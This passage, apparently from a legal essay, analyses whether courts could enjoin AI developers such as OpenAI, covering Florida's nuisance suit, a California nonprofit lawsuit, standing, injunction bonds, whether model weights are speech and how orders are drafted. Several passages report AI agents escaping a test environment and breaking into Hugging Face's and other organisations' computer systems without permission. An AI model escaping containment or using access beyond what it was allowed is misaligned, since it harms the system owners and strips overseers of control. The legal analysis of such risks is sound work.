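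But a gun manufacturer can argue that it no longer controls a gun once it has sold it. OpenAI lacks that excuse because it runs ChatGPT on machines it controls and can change or withdraw the service at any time. A developer that publishes a model's weights is more like the gun manufacturer, because other people then decide how the model is used. Because of this, a nuisance claim could be harder to win over an open-weight release than over a hosted model, even though the release can't be undone. A plaintiff would have to respond that the developer did control the decision to publish.

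### Florida's advantage on irreparable harm

A plaintiff seeking a temporary injunction in Florida must show four things:

1. It has a substantial likelihood of success.
2. It has no adequate remedy at law.
3. It will suffer irreparable harm without the order.
4. The order will serve the public interest.

The second and third items are the two that Laycock considered equivalent. Florida's appeals courts make both much easier for a government to satisfy. If a public body asks for an injunction to enforce its police power (its general authority to protect health, safety and welfare), the judge presumes irreparable harm and ignores whether other legal remedies are available. A Miami appeals court stated the rule in *Metropolitan Dade County v. O'Brien* (1995).

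So the state could win a temporary injunction without proving that irreparable harm is about to happen. It would still have to prove a substantial likelihood that OpenAI is breaking the law, and most of the dispute would shift to that question, much as it did in Cameo's trademark case against OpenAI.

This presumption makes sense when a legislature has already decided that some conduct is harmful. Florida's legislature made deceptive trade practices unlawful, so a judge need not reconsider whether deception hurts the public. The legislature has made no such decision about training frontier models. Florida can correctly reply that ending nuisances is one of the oldest uses of the police power, but the parties dispute whether training a model is a nuisance. The presumption should therefore help the state more with its requests about children and advertising than with its request to halt development.

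In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court made it harder for a federal agency to get a preliminary injunction. It held that the National Labor Relations Board must satisfy the ordinary four-factor test because Congress had not clearly provided otherwise. That ruling doesn't bind a Florida state judge applying Florida law, so the state had good reason to fight for the case's return to Highlands County.

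Florida still argued that OpenAI's systems were dangerous. According to Slashdot, the state wrote that only "the grace of the Almighty" had kept one of the company's agents from compromising a water supply or shutting down a power grid. Florida also quoted Paul Christiano, who said when he joined OpenAI's board in September that he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

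Christiano's remark is more useful than the one about the Almighty. "Irreversible" and "very near term" closely match what a plaintiff must show to get an injunction before trial, and he sits on the defendant's board. But a meaningful risk may be well below 50%, and he was talking about rapid progress in AI generally. In its point about the water supply, Florida also concedes that no such harm has happened. A judge who accepts that OpenAI has avoided it by luck still has to decide how likely it is to happen before trial.

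### "Tie them to the mast"

The most original part of Florida's motion is its use of the industry's own calls for restraint. The state described the motion as a rare request for an injunction that the defendants had publicly endorsed, and wrote, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." (In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them.) Besides Christiano's statement, Florida cited an OpenAI essay, "An Alien Mind", and the open letter from about 1,300 AI employees, both of which call for enforced slowdowns if necessary.

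This is good evidence that people at OpenAI take the danger seriously, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept this order or that the order would do it no harm. A company can sincerely want every developer to slow down and still suffer if a court slows only that company, because its rivals would use the time to overtake it. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, made roughly this point when he told Axios that the company wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry and "not just one company". He also said that developing AI safely starts with what companies do themselves.

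Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down. OpenAI could join by agreeing to a consent order, which a judge can enforce like any other injunction. If it doesn't agree, the judge has to apply the usual test for an injunction, and a defendant's public support for regulation doesn't show that it has broken a law.

OpenAI had recently announced that it was pausing training on its most capable models. Walker and Lotz report that it would resume only after adding safeguards and making "alignment improvements." That sounds close to what Florida wants. The main difference is that Florida wants a third party, rather than OpenAI, to decide when the safeguards are good enough.

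OpenAI can argue that a new model is unlikely to hurt anyone before trial if the company isn't training one, while Florida can argue that an order would burden OpenAI little because the company has already stopped. The judge in *Doe v. OpenAI* ordered the company to keep an account locked even though it had already locked it voluntarily, and the judge in the "io" case refused to rely on a promise that would expire. OpenAI's promise to pause has no fixed end date, but the company can end the pause whenever it is satisfied, so the promise is probably also too weak to defeat a request for an order by itself.

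The order also does not match the evidence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test of a system OpenAI had already built, and a ban on developing new models would not stop the company from testing its existing ones. If Florida's best evidence is a series of escapes, its most natural request is for better containment, and a judge nervous about halting development might grant that instead.

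OpenAI could also ask why Florida waited almost four months after suing before it requested a temporary injunction. The state could reasonably answer that the case spent much of the summer in federal court, and that the Hugging Face attack and the reports of other incidents came after the complaint. Still, Florida did not ask for an emergency order, so OpenAI can respond before the judge decides.

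### Four nonprofits against five companies

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California state court in San Francisco. The nonprofits are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They aim to stop the companies from developing advanced AI, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026).

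Suing all five together reduces one problem with Florida's case, that stopping OpenAI alone leaves its rivals free to build the same thing. But Chinese developers such as Moonshot would still be unaffected, as would any American company the groups left out. The groups also have to prove their case against each defendant separately, and a break-in by OpenAI's agents is not evidence that Meta has broken the law.

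In their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups argue that the companies do not understand their systems well enough to control them and have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm. Like Florida, they quote company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Google DeepMind wrote in a paper that AI at or above human level could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has acknowledged concerns about keeping humans in control of superintelligence. The groups also cite a 2015 remark by Altman, which sounds at least partly like a joke, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

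Amodei's estimate of a 25% risk of disaster is the most striking, and a judge might well think that no company should run such a risk. But Amodei gave no date, and his estimate, like Christiano's forecast, covers AI as a whole rather than any one company's next model.

The groups sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A court can issue an injunction against anyone who "proposes to engage" in such a practice, so a plaintiff doesn't have to wait for the act. Because the law covers "unlawful" practices, a plaintiff can usually use it to challenge a business practice that breaks some other statute, even if that statute gives private people no right to sue.

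The groups can base a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law on public nuisance. Under the state's nuisance law, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it has injured them in a special way, different from what everyone else suffers. That is hard to show when the feared harm is that AI will kill everybody. But creating a public nuisance is also a misdemeanour in California, so a private group can argue that it is an "unlawful" business practice and sue under the Unfair Competition Law instead. The groups could also base a claim on AI agents entering other people's computer systems without permission, which another California statute prohibits. A company would answer that such statutes usually require someone to act knowingly and that it did not know what its agents were doing, though this defence is weaker now that the companies publish lists of such incidents.

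"Unfair" is a looser standard. California courts have never settled on one test for it in consumer cases, and some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness. A sympathetic judge could use that test to condemn reckless development without finding that it breaks any other law. But California judges can refuse an injunction under this statute if it would draw them into complicated economic policy that legislators or regulators should decide, and an injunction covering five AI companies' entire research programmes seems likely to do that.

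Private plaintiffs suing under the Unfair Competition Law can win an injunction and get back money the defendant took from them, but they can't collect damages. The groups' complaint, filed on 12 November, asks for an injunction at the end of the case. A preliminary injunction requires a separate motion like Florida's, and no such motion had been reported by early December. Defendants in California have 30 days after service to respond, so none of the five companies had to answer before 12 December.

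Starting with a complaint is risky. The groups say the companies are rapidly approaching a point where AI improves itself without human help, and if that is right, a final order in 2029 could come too late. A defendant might also quote Judge Frank's statement to xAI that someone who really feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner. But the groups have sensible reasons to wait. A preliminary motion would force them to prove their case before they had seen the companies' internal documents, and Bray warns that a judge who predicts early that a plaintiff will lose tends to stick to that prediction. The groups can still file a motion when a developer announces a specific model.

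### Fear and expertise are not enough for standing

Private plaintiffs must also show that they have a personal stake in the dispute. In federal court, this means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A future injury must be imminent.

The Supreme Court took a strict view of when a future injury gives standing in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). The plaintiffs were lawyers, journalists and human-rights workers who spoke to foreigners the US government might want to monitor, and who had spent money to avoid surveillance. The Court held that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and it was reluctant to find standing based on a chain of guesses about what other people would decide. In a footnote, it accepted that a "substantial risk" has sometimes been enough. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), it said that someone exposed to a future harm can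 seek an injunction if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial".

The scientists would have difficulty meeting even the more lenient wording. A biological attack would depend on a series of choices by an unknown person, the kind of chain the Court disliked in *Clapper*. The scientists would also have to explain why an attack that would endanger everybody is likely to reach them.

In 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a Hawaii resident with a law degree, sued OpenAI without a lawyer. He wanted to keep its products out of the state until it adopted the safety measures that the company had itself called for, as he explained in *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* in Scientific American. Florida makes a more ambitious version of this argument. Hunt brought five claims under state law: public nuisance, three kinds of product liability, and the public trust doctrine, which requires the state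 to protect certain natural resources for everyone.

OpenAI replied that nuisance law doesn't cover "potential and abstract harm" from people using something that is legal to sell, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). It added that Hunt was raising policy questions that a court could not settle without weighing the interests of society as a whole.

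The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) in September 2025. Hunt had argued that his expertise in AI safety gave him a personal stake, but he lost for lack of standing (Midpage, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc*, 2025). Knowing more than other people about a danger makes someone a good witness, but it isn't the injury that standing requires. The ruling matters for the scientists because expertise is their main qualification too.

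The judge let Hunt revise every claim except the one about public trust. Hunt did so and asked for a restraining order, and in October the judge told OpenAI to respond (Mealey's, 2025, *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order*). That order doesn't indicate who will win.

In March 2026 another individual, a man in Vermont, asked the state's Superior Court for an emergency order to prevent OpenAI from changing its software, the opposite of a safety pause (*Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC*, 2026). He said that he had identified four different "entities". The judge denied his motions the day after he filed them.

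### Staff time as an injury

State courts don't have to follow the federal rules on standing, and California makes it easier for private groups to sue. Its Unfair Competition Law once let almost anyone sue on behalf of the public. Voters narrowed the law in 2004, after complaints that lawyers were using it to extract settlements from small businesses. Private plaintiffs must now have suffered an actual injury and lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging.

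Advocacy groups don't usually lose money to the companies they oppose, but the California Supreme Court accepted staff time as a loss in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023). Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy discouraging doctors in its network from referring patients to providers outside it. The doctors' association said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising doctors on how to respond. The court held that a group can sue if it has diverted resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission, but money spent on the lawsuit or on preparing for it doesn't count.

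The federal rule on standing is now much stricter. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by devoting money to advocacy against a policy it dislikes. The four nonprofits would therefore have a much weaker claim to standing in federal court than in the state court they chose.

If the companies moved the case to federal court, they couldn't easily use this rule to end it. A federal court that finds no standing in a case moved from state court must normally send it back rather than dismiss it.

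Some of the groups may find it harder than others to prove that they diverted staff time. An organisation that exists to warn people about AI is doing its ordinary job when it warns them about a new model. Public Citizen works on issues including elections, drug prices and climate change, so it can more plausibly say that AI companies have pulled its staff away from other work. The Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, might say the same. If at least one group has standing, the lawsuit can continue.

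The scientists could also try this route, but they would first need to have suffered a loss. A laboratory might qualify if it had to pay for new screening because a model made dangerous requests more common. Professors who were only worried probably would not qualify, and they would do better to take their test results to an attorney general.

### Two sets of rules in California

If the groups establish standing and ask for a preliminary injunction, a California judge will consider how likely they are to win and how the harm to them without an order compares with the harm to the defendant with one. A strong case on either question can make up for a weaker case on the other, but a plaintiff with no chance of winning can't get an order. Section 526 of the Code of Civil Procedure lists "great or irreparable injury" during the lawsuit among the grounds for an injunction. The woman who sued OpenAI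 over her ex-boyfriend relied on that section in Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026).

This test is more flexible than *Winter* and doesn't separately require the plaintiff to show that harm is more likely than not. A California judge could weigh a modest chance of catastrophe against the harm from delay, roughly as Posner suggested.

The groups would also want the judge to count harm to the public, because their own loss is a few hundred hours of staff time, which nobody would call irreparable. They have some support in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), where the California Supreme Court confirmed that a private plaintiff with standing under the Unfair Competition Law can seek an injunction whose main purpose is to protect the public from future injury. The lost staff time would give the groups standing, and they could then argue about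 the public harm from bioweapons.

If California's attorney general sued instead, the state would not need to show any loss and would also benefit from a presumption in its favour. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a county accused the operator of a hazardous-waste site of violating its zoning rules. The California Supreme Court held that if a government sues under a law that specifically authorises injunctions and shows a reasonable probability that it will win, the judge should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. If the defendant rebuts this by showing that the injunction would cause it "grave or irreparable harm", the judge compares the actual harms on each side.

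A developer could probably make that showing against an order to stop all frontier development, because it could lose customers, staff and its place in the market. It would have more trouble if the state asked for a 60-day delay or better-contained tests. The presumption therefore favours modest requests, which gives an attorney general another reason to limit what they ask for.

California has already used its Unfair Competition Law to get a sweeping order against technology companies. In 2020 the state and three cities sued Uber and Lyft for treating their drivers as contractors, and a judge ordered both companies to stop. The companies said they might have to shut down in California. An appeals court put the order on hold and then upheld it, but voters changed the law that November, before the order took effect. The state won because the legislature had recently passed a statute defining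 which workers count as employees, and no comparable statute defines when a model is too dangerous to train.

### A nuisance that has not happened yet

Florida can avoid the standing problem and perhaps the ordinary proof of irreparable harm, but it still has to show that OpenAI is creating a nuisance. If the nuisance is a future catastrophe, it falls under a special body of law that courts call anticipatory nuisance.

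A neighbour who wants to block a planned slaughterhouse or fireworks factory generally has to show a high probability, or in some states practical certainty, that it will become a nuisance. Otherwise the neighbour has to wait and sue if it does. Most threatened nuisances are smells, noise or traffic, so waiting is rarely disastrous.

*Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981) shows that a plaintiff can win a court order before the harm it fears has happened. SCA ran a landfill for toxic chemicals above an abandoned coal mine in a small Illinois village. Regulators had approved the site, but the village feared that the ground would sink, crack the clay around the waste and let chemicals escape into the water, or that chemicals would mix and explode. After a 104-day trial, the judge ordered SCA to close the site and dig up the waste. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the order because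 it thought serious injury was highly probable and saw no need to wait for it to happen.

Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought "highly probable" was too demanding for a danger of this kind. He thought the more severe the threatened harm, the less probable a plaintiff should have to show it is. That standard would help plaintiffs in an AI case a lot, but Ryan was writing only for himself, and judges in Florida and California don't have to follow Illinois law.

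The village also had much better evidence than anyone has about an AI catastrophe. Its experts could identify the chemicals, measure how the ground was moving and explain how that movement would release them. The village won a permanent injunction after more than 100 days of trial, while Florida wants its order before a trial has started.

Florida could instead argue that the nuisance already exists. OpenAI's agents have broken into other organisations' systems, and the state can call that an interference with public safety without having to predict a global catastrophe. Walker and Lotz note, however, that most incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. A judge who accepted this argument would have good grounds to order OpenAI to contain its agents better. To stop the company from developing its next model, Florida would probably have to return to the prediction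 and show that the model itself is likely to be a nuisance.

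## What weighs against an order even if the harm is irreparable?

Even if the scientists find a legal ground for their suit and persuade the judge that publishing the model's weights will probably cause irreparable harm, they can still lose, as the plaintiffs in the sonar case did. The judge also has to weigh the public interest and the hardship to the developer, decide whether the weights are protected speech, and write an order that the developer can understand and obey.

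### What a delay costs the developer and its users

If the scientists get their order and then lose at trial, the developer will have missed months of sales. In federal court it usually can't recover more than the bond the scientists posted, so it can argue that it faces irreparable harm too.

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, raised this kind of hardship when Amazon sued to keep the AI shopping agent in its Comet browser out of Amazon customers' accounts. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that Perplexity warned it could lose its "first-mover advantage", users, market share and momentum under an order. Judge Maxine Chesney, in San Francisco, still granted the preliminary injunction in March 2026. Courthouse News reports that she thought the hardships favoured Amazon because people could still use Comet on other websites. A judge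 could apply similar reasoning to an order that let a developer host its new model but not publish the weights, though not to an order that stopped all development.

A halt can also do damage that lasts after it ends. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded, the Interior Department stopped deepwater drilling for six months. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, permits fell sharply and two drillers later went bankrupt. An AI developer could similarly lose researchers and customers. But its data centres could still run other models, whereas a rig earns nothing when it can't drill.

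Developers have survived several short delays. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models for less than three weeks, and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic then raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record. Eleven days after its shares began trading, the company announced that it would put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Such a company would struggle to argue that a 90-day order would ruin it. But a company loses less when it chooses when to pause than when a court stops it just before a launch, and these short delays don't suggest that a two-year ban would cost it little.

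An order would also harm users. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and recalls losing his father to a disease that became curable a few years later. The judge should count any deaths that a delay would cause, but should also ask the developer for the kind of proof the scientists have to supply. The developer should show which treatment would come sooner without the order, and why researchers can't use existing models in the meantime.

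Lichtman adds that courts usually overlook irreparable gains. A mistaken ruling leaves one side with a loss it shouldn't have suffered, but it can also give the other side a gain it shouldn't have had, and some of those gains can't be undone. If the judge refuses the order and the scientists later win, the developer will have spent two years gaining customers with a model it had no right to release, which is an extra reason to grant the order. A wrongful order would give the scientists no commercial windfall, but it would give one to a company that had sued to slow down a competitor, so a judge should be warier of that kind of plaintiff.

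Lichtman also thinks judges should put the most weight on who will probably win, because they can estimate that better than hard-to-measure gains and losses. Bray believes the reverse. Lichtman's approach would hurt anyone suing on an untested legal theory. But Lichtman accepts that looking only at the merits reduces the number of mistakes but ignores how bad they are, and people who fear a catastrophe care mostly about how bad the worst mistake would be.

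### Who pays if the order was wrong?

Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(c), a judge may grant a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction only if the plaintiff gives security "in an amount that the court considers proper" (University of Iowa, *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*). This security, called an injunction bond, compensates the defendant if the order proves wrongful.

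Judges have no settled method for pricing a delayed AI model, but a rough estimate of the developer's loss from a 90-day delay is

*R* × *g* × *m* × 90/365

where *R* is the developer's yearly revenue, *g* is the proportion by which the new model would raise it, and *m* is the share of that extra revenue left after costs. With invented figures of $50 billion, 30% and 50%, the loss is about $1.8 billion. The developer could ask for much more by counting all its revenue for those 90 days, about $12 billion, but it would still be selling its older models. The scientists would argue for much less, since many customers would simply buy the new model three months later. If the delay lost only a tenth of the extra sales for good, the figure would be under $200 million.

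Even a $1.8 billion bond would probably end the case for a group of university scientists. A surety company will guarantee a bond for a fee, but it usually wants collateral, and a fee of just 1% would be $18 million.

Federal judges often ask for far less. Precedent in many circuits lets them require a nominal bond or none, according to Law360's *DOJ Seeking Steep Costs To Make Challengers Think Twice*. In *Friends of the Earth v. Brinegar* (1975), the Ninth Circuit cut an environmental group's bond from $4.5 million to $1,000 because the larger sum would have kept such groups out of court. But in *Habitat Education Center v. U.S. Forest Service* (2010), Posner refused to exempt nonprofits from the bond requirement and upheld a $10,000 bond.

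Perplexity asked for a $1 billion bond, based on its market valuation, but Chesney required none. PPC Land reports that she thought the order didn't threaten the whole company, and that she had too little information to estimate what losing access to Amazon accounts would cost it. Amazon could easily have paid, so its finances don't explain the decision. A developer that wants a large bond will have to prove what the specific order would cost it, which may mean showing its sales forecasts to the plaintiff.

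Governments can often avoid posting a bond. Rule 65(c) exempts the United States. The Florida Senate's *Injunctions sought by the state pursuant to statute shall issue without bond* (2022) exempts the state when it seeks an injunction under its consumer-protection statute, which covers Florida's deception claim against OpenAI. The public nuisance claim may fall outside that exemption, but a state court rule lets the judge waive the bond for any request by the state. The same rule, quoted in a Florida Supreme Court opinion on Justia, requires no bond for an order "issued solely to prevent physical injury". Private plaintiffs who feared a biological attack could try to use that exception, though a judge might think it was meant for cases involving stalkers and violent partners.

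The four nonprofits in California have no such exemption. California requires private plaintiffs to post security for a preliminary injunction unless they are too poor to do so, and Public Citizen would struggle to show that it is too poor. The size of the security would therefore matter a great deal if the groups ever asked for an order before trial.

Plaintiffs who sue a federal agency for lifting a restriction on a model can also expect the government to demand a bond. The presidential memo *Ensuring the Enforcement of Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(c)* made it Trump administration policy to demand one from anyone seeking an injunction against the federal government.

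### Would rivals build it anyway?

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. The essay also supports slowing down and letting the government block some models, so its objection is to a general halt, not to every order.

The objection is stronger against an injunction than against a law. A federal injunction binds the defendant, its officers and employees, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them, according to Rule 65(d) as reproduced on CustomsMobile. It wouldn't bind a rival that trains its own model, in California or in China, because that rival isn't acting in concert with the defendant.

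A pause by one company may achieve little. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used its model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay in training pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is presumably so small because Anthropic continues its research and can use what it learns when training resumes.

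If that ratio held, a 90-day ban on one company's training would give the world four to six more days. A judge who followed Wood's approach in the carp case and counted only the risk the order removes would have very little to weigh against a loss of $1.8 billion.

However, the estimate measures when dangerous capabilities arrive and doesn't count the security and alignment work that Anthropic says the six weeks are for. It also has little bearing on an order against publishing weights. If the danger is that strangers would have the weights, a 90-day order delays that danger by 90 days, unless someone else publishes an equivalent model first.

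The developer also can't use the estimate without weakening its own case. If a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by less than a week, it probably postpones cures by about as little. The developer can consistently argue that an order would be expensive for the company and useless to everyone else, but it would then have trouble arguing that the order would also cause many patients to die.

Some kinds of order would slow progress more. Lifland also modelled a rule that developers must wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research. On the generous assumption that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. But a court would need to base such an order on a legal wrong, and it is hard to see what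 existing law a company breaks by using its own model for research.

A court also can't do much about China. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead. He would still pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international deal. A president could attempt this, but a judge has nothing to offer China in a negotiation.

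Scientists can fairly reply that other people's conduct doesn't make the defendant's lawful, just as a factory isn't allowed to keep poisoning a river because another factory upstream does the same. But a judge deciding a preliminary injunction has to consider how much good an order would do, and that depends partly on what others are doing.

The competition argument would hurt the scientists' case most if the federal government made it. A judge can discount an AI executive's warning that China will win as self-interested. But the government can also submit its views in a private lawsuit, and if defence officials swore that the country needed the model, the judge might well defer to them, as the Supreme Court deferred to the Navy in *Winter*.

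### Are a model's weights speech?

An order that forbids speech before it happens is a prior restraint, which US courts presume unconstitutional. This presumption applies even when a private group asks for the order, because a judge's order is an act of government.

In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart voted for the newspapers because he couldn't say that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. That standard is much stricter than *Winter*'s requirement that harm be "likely." The judge in the hydrogen bomb case thought the government had met it, but the scientists almost certainly couldn't meet it.

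So a lot depends on whether weights are speech, and the closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s the US government regulated encryption software as if it were a weapon, and people needed a licence to post it online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for him because programmers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas to each other. But the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, so *Bernstein* isn't binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is protected speech, but said courts must also consider what the code makes a computer do.

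In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a hacker magazine had posted DeCSS, a program that defeats the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech but upheld a permanent injunction against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed. Courts apply a less strict test to such "content-neutral" orders, which must serve a substantial government interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. In 2003 California's Supreme Court used similar reasoning to hold that a preliminary injunction against the same program was not a prior restraint.

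Weights are harder to classify as speech than source code is, because a training process produces them and nobody can read an idea in a list of a trillion numbers. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), a paper about copyright, describes a model by itself as "an inert artifact" that only technical experts with substantial computing resources can use. The developer would answer that researchers study weights, and that a digital music recording is also a list of numbers nobody can read. A court might accept this and treat weights like DeCSS, as speech that also performs a function.

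The kind of harm would then matter. If the scientists fear that the model will break into computers, they are objecting to what it does, as in *Corley*. But if they fear that it will explain how to make a pathogen, they are objecting to information, and the order starts to resemble the one against the hydrogen bomb article. The First Amendment could therefore make it easier to stop a model over hacking than over biological weapons, even though a biological attack could be far worse.

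If weights are speech, the developer also has a stronger claim of hardship, because courts treat even a brief loss of speech rights as irreparable harm. The usual reason given is that money can't make up for lost speech. Lichtman calls this reason "ridiculous". He thinks a civil rights activist would often give up one Sunday's demonstration for the funding to hold ten the following week. His objection seems even stronger for weights, because a developer can publish the same files after waiting 90 days.

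With a hosted model, the question is whether its output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother blamed a chatbot for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company hadn't explained why words produced by a language model should count as speech. She let the company argue that its users have a right to receive speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

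Judges have been more protective of speech when a person uses AI to say something. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge in Sacramento blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. In a separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised but didn't answer the question of whether a platform still expresses a human view if it leaves decisions about content to an AI system.

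A court might also treat an order to switch off a hosted model as closing a business. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop as a nuisance because customers were using it for prostitution, which had nothing to do with the books. Florida could make a similar argument about AI agents that break into computers. It would have more trouble with a chatbot that encourages suicide, because the harm comes from the chatbot's words. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Court threw out an order that had shut down a newspaper as a nuisance.

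An order against training has the least to do with speech, since the developer isn't yet communicating anything. The developer could still argue that stopping it from creating a model also stops it from ever publishing that model.

### One plaintiff and one indivisible release

In federal court, the developer would also argue that a few scientists can't obtain an order that stops the whole world from downloading a model. It would cite *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court considered injunctions that had blocked President Trump's order on birthright citizenship for everyone in the country. Six justices held that federal judges probably can't issue an injunction broader than necessary to give complete relief to the plaintiffs who have standing.

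This argument should fail for published weights. Barrett, who wrote the opinion, gave the example of someone who plays loud music at night. If one neighbour sues, a judge can order the person to turn the music off, even though the whole street benefits, because it can't be turned off for one house only. Similarly, a developer can't publish weights to everyone except the people who would use them to hurt the scientists, because nobody knows who those people are.

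It is easier to restrict a hosted model for some users and leave it available to others. OpenAI can lock one man's account, or try to keep children in Florida off ChatGPT, without affecting anyone else. But companies can't always separate their users this way. The government had barred only foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two models, but the company withdrew them from everybody in June because it couldn't sort its users by nationality.

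*CASA* interprets a statute about the federal courts, so state courts in Florida and California don't have to follow it. OpenAI could still object that a judge in Highlands County shouldn't decide what happens in a data centre in another state.

### What counts as a new model?

Rule 65(d) requires a federal judge to state an injunction's terms specifically and to describe "in reasonable detail" what it forbids, without referring to another document. Fairness requires this because a company that disobeys can face heavy fines. According to Law360's summary, Florida wants to stop OpenAI from developing models without "third-party guardrails". A judge who granted that would have to specify who the third party is, what guardrails would suffice, and what counts as developing a model.

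A ban on new models would have to define "new model", which is hard. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers update their models' weights almost weekly, sometimes to add a feature and sometimes to fix a fault. If every update counted as a new model, the ban would stop OpenAI from making ChatGPT safer. If only a model trained from scratch counted, the company could keep training an old model until it was far more capable.

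A judge could instead ban any training run above a set amount of computing power. Ball points out that earlier rules of this kind would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from further training after the main run. A ban based on test scores would avoid that problem, but the developer might not know the score until it had trained the model. Ball concludes that the law should regulate the company rather than the model. That may be good advice for a legislature, but a judge who supervised everything a company does with AI would be acting as its regulator.

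A company may also follow the wording of an order while defeating its purpose. When a judge blocked the 2010 drilling moratorium, the Interior Department withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but the Fifth Circuit reversed because the injunction covered only the first moratorium. A developer could similarly withhold the model named in an order and release a slightly different one.

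Apple tried something comparable in its dispute with Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*. A judge had ordered Apple to let app developers link to outside ways of paying. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on purchases made through them and added a warning screen that the judge thought was meant to scare people off. She held Apple in contempt, and the Ninth Circuit agreed but narrowed the remedy. In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a company can be in contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when the text doesn't mention what the company did. If Apple wins, anyone drafting an order against an AI developer will have to anticipate loopholes.

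Someone also has to check that the developer obeys the order. Anyone can see whether a company has published a model's weights or still offers a hosted model, but training happens inside a private data centre. The Federal Trade Commission faced a similar problem in 2021, when it ordered Everalbum, a photo app, to delete face-recognition models trained on its users' pictures. Perez explains that the commission relied on the company's own sworn statement, because an outsider can't easily tell whether someone has kept a copy.

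A judge could do better by appointing a monitor. Amodei has proposed that all frontier developers give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. If a developer already has such evaluators, a court could order it to let them report on whether training has stopped. This would be cheaper than bringing in new people, although the judge would want to know who pays the evaluators.

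### Smaller orders

Many of these problems shrink if the plaintiffs ask for less.

| Order | What the judge must define | How anyone could check |
|---|---|---|
| No training of new models | What counts as new | A monitor inside the company |
| No publication of weights for 90 days | The model and its close variants | Look for the files online |
| Outside testing before release | The tester, the tests and a passing result | The tester's report |
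| Staged access | Who gets access first, and what allows the next stage | The developer's access records |
| Notice before release | How many days, and to whom | The notice itself |

Aviation regulators have long issued orders that end when the company fixes the problem. In 2013, after two battery incidents on Boeing 787s, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft until operators modified the battery system. The order had no end date and didn't depend on finishing the accident investigation. The agency could do this because it employs engineers who can judge a repair. A court has no such staff, so it would need an outside expert or a condition simple enough to test.

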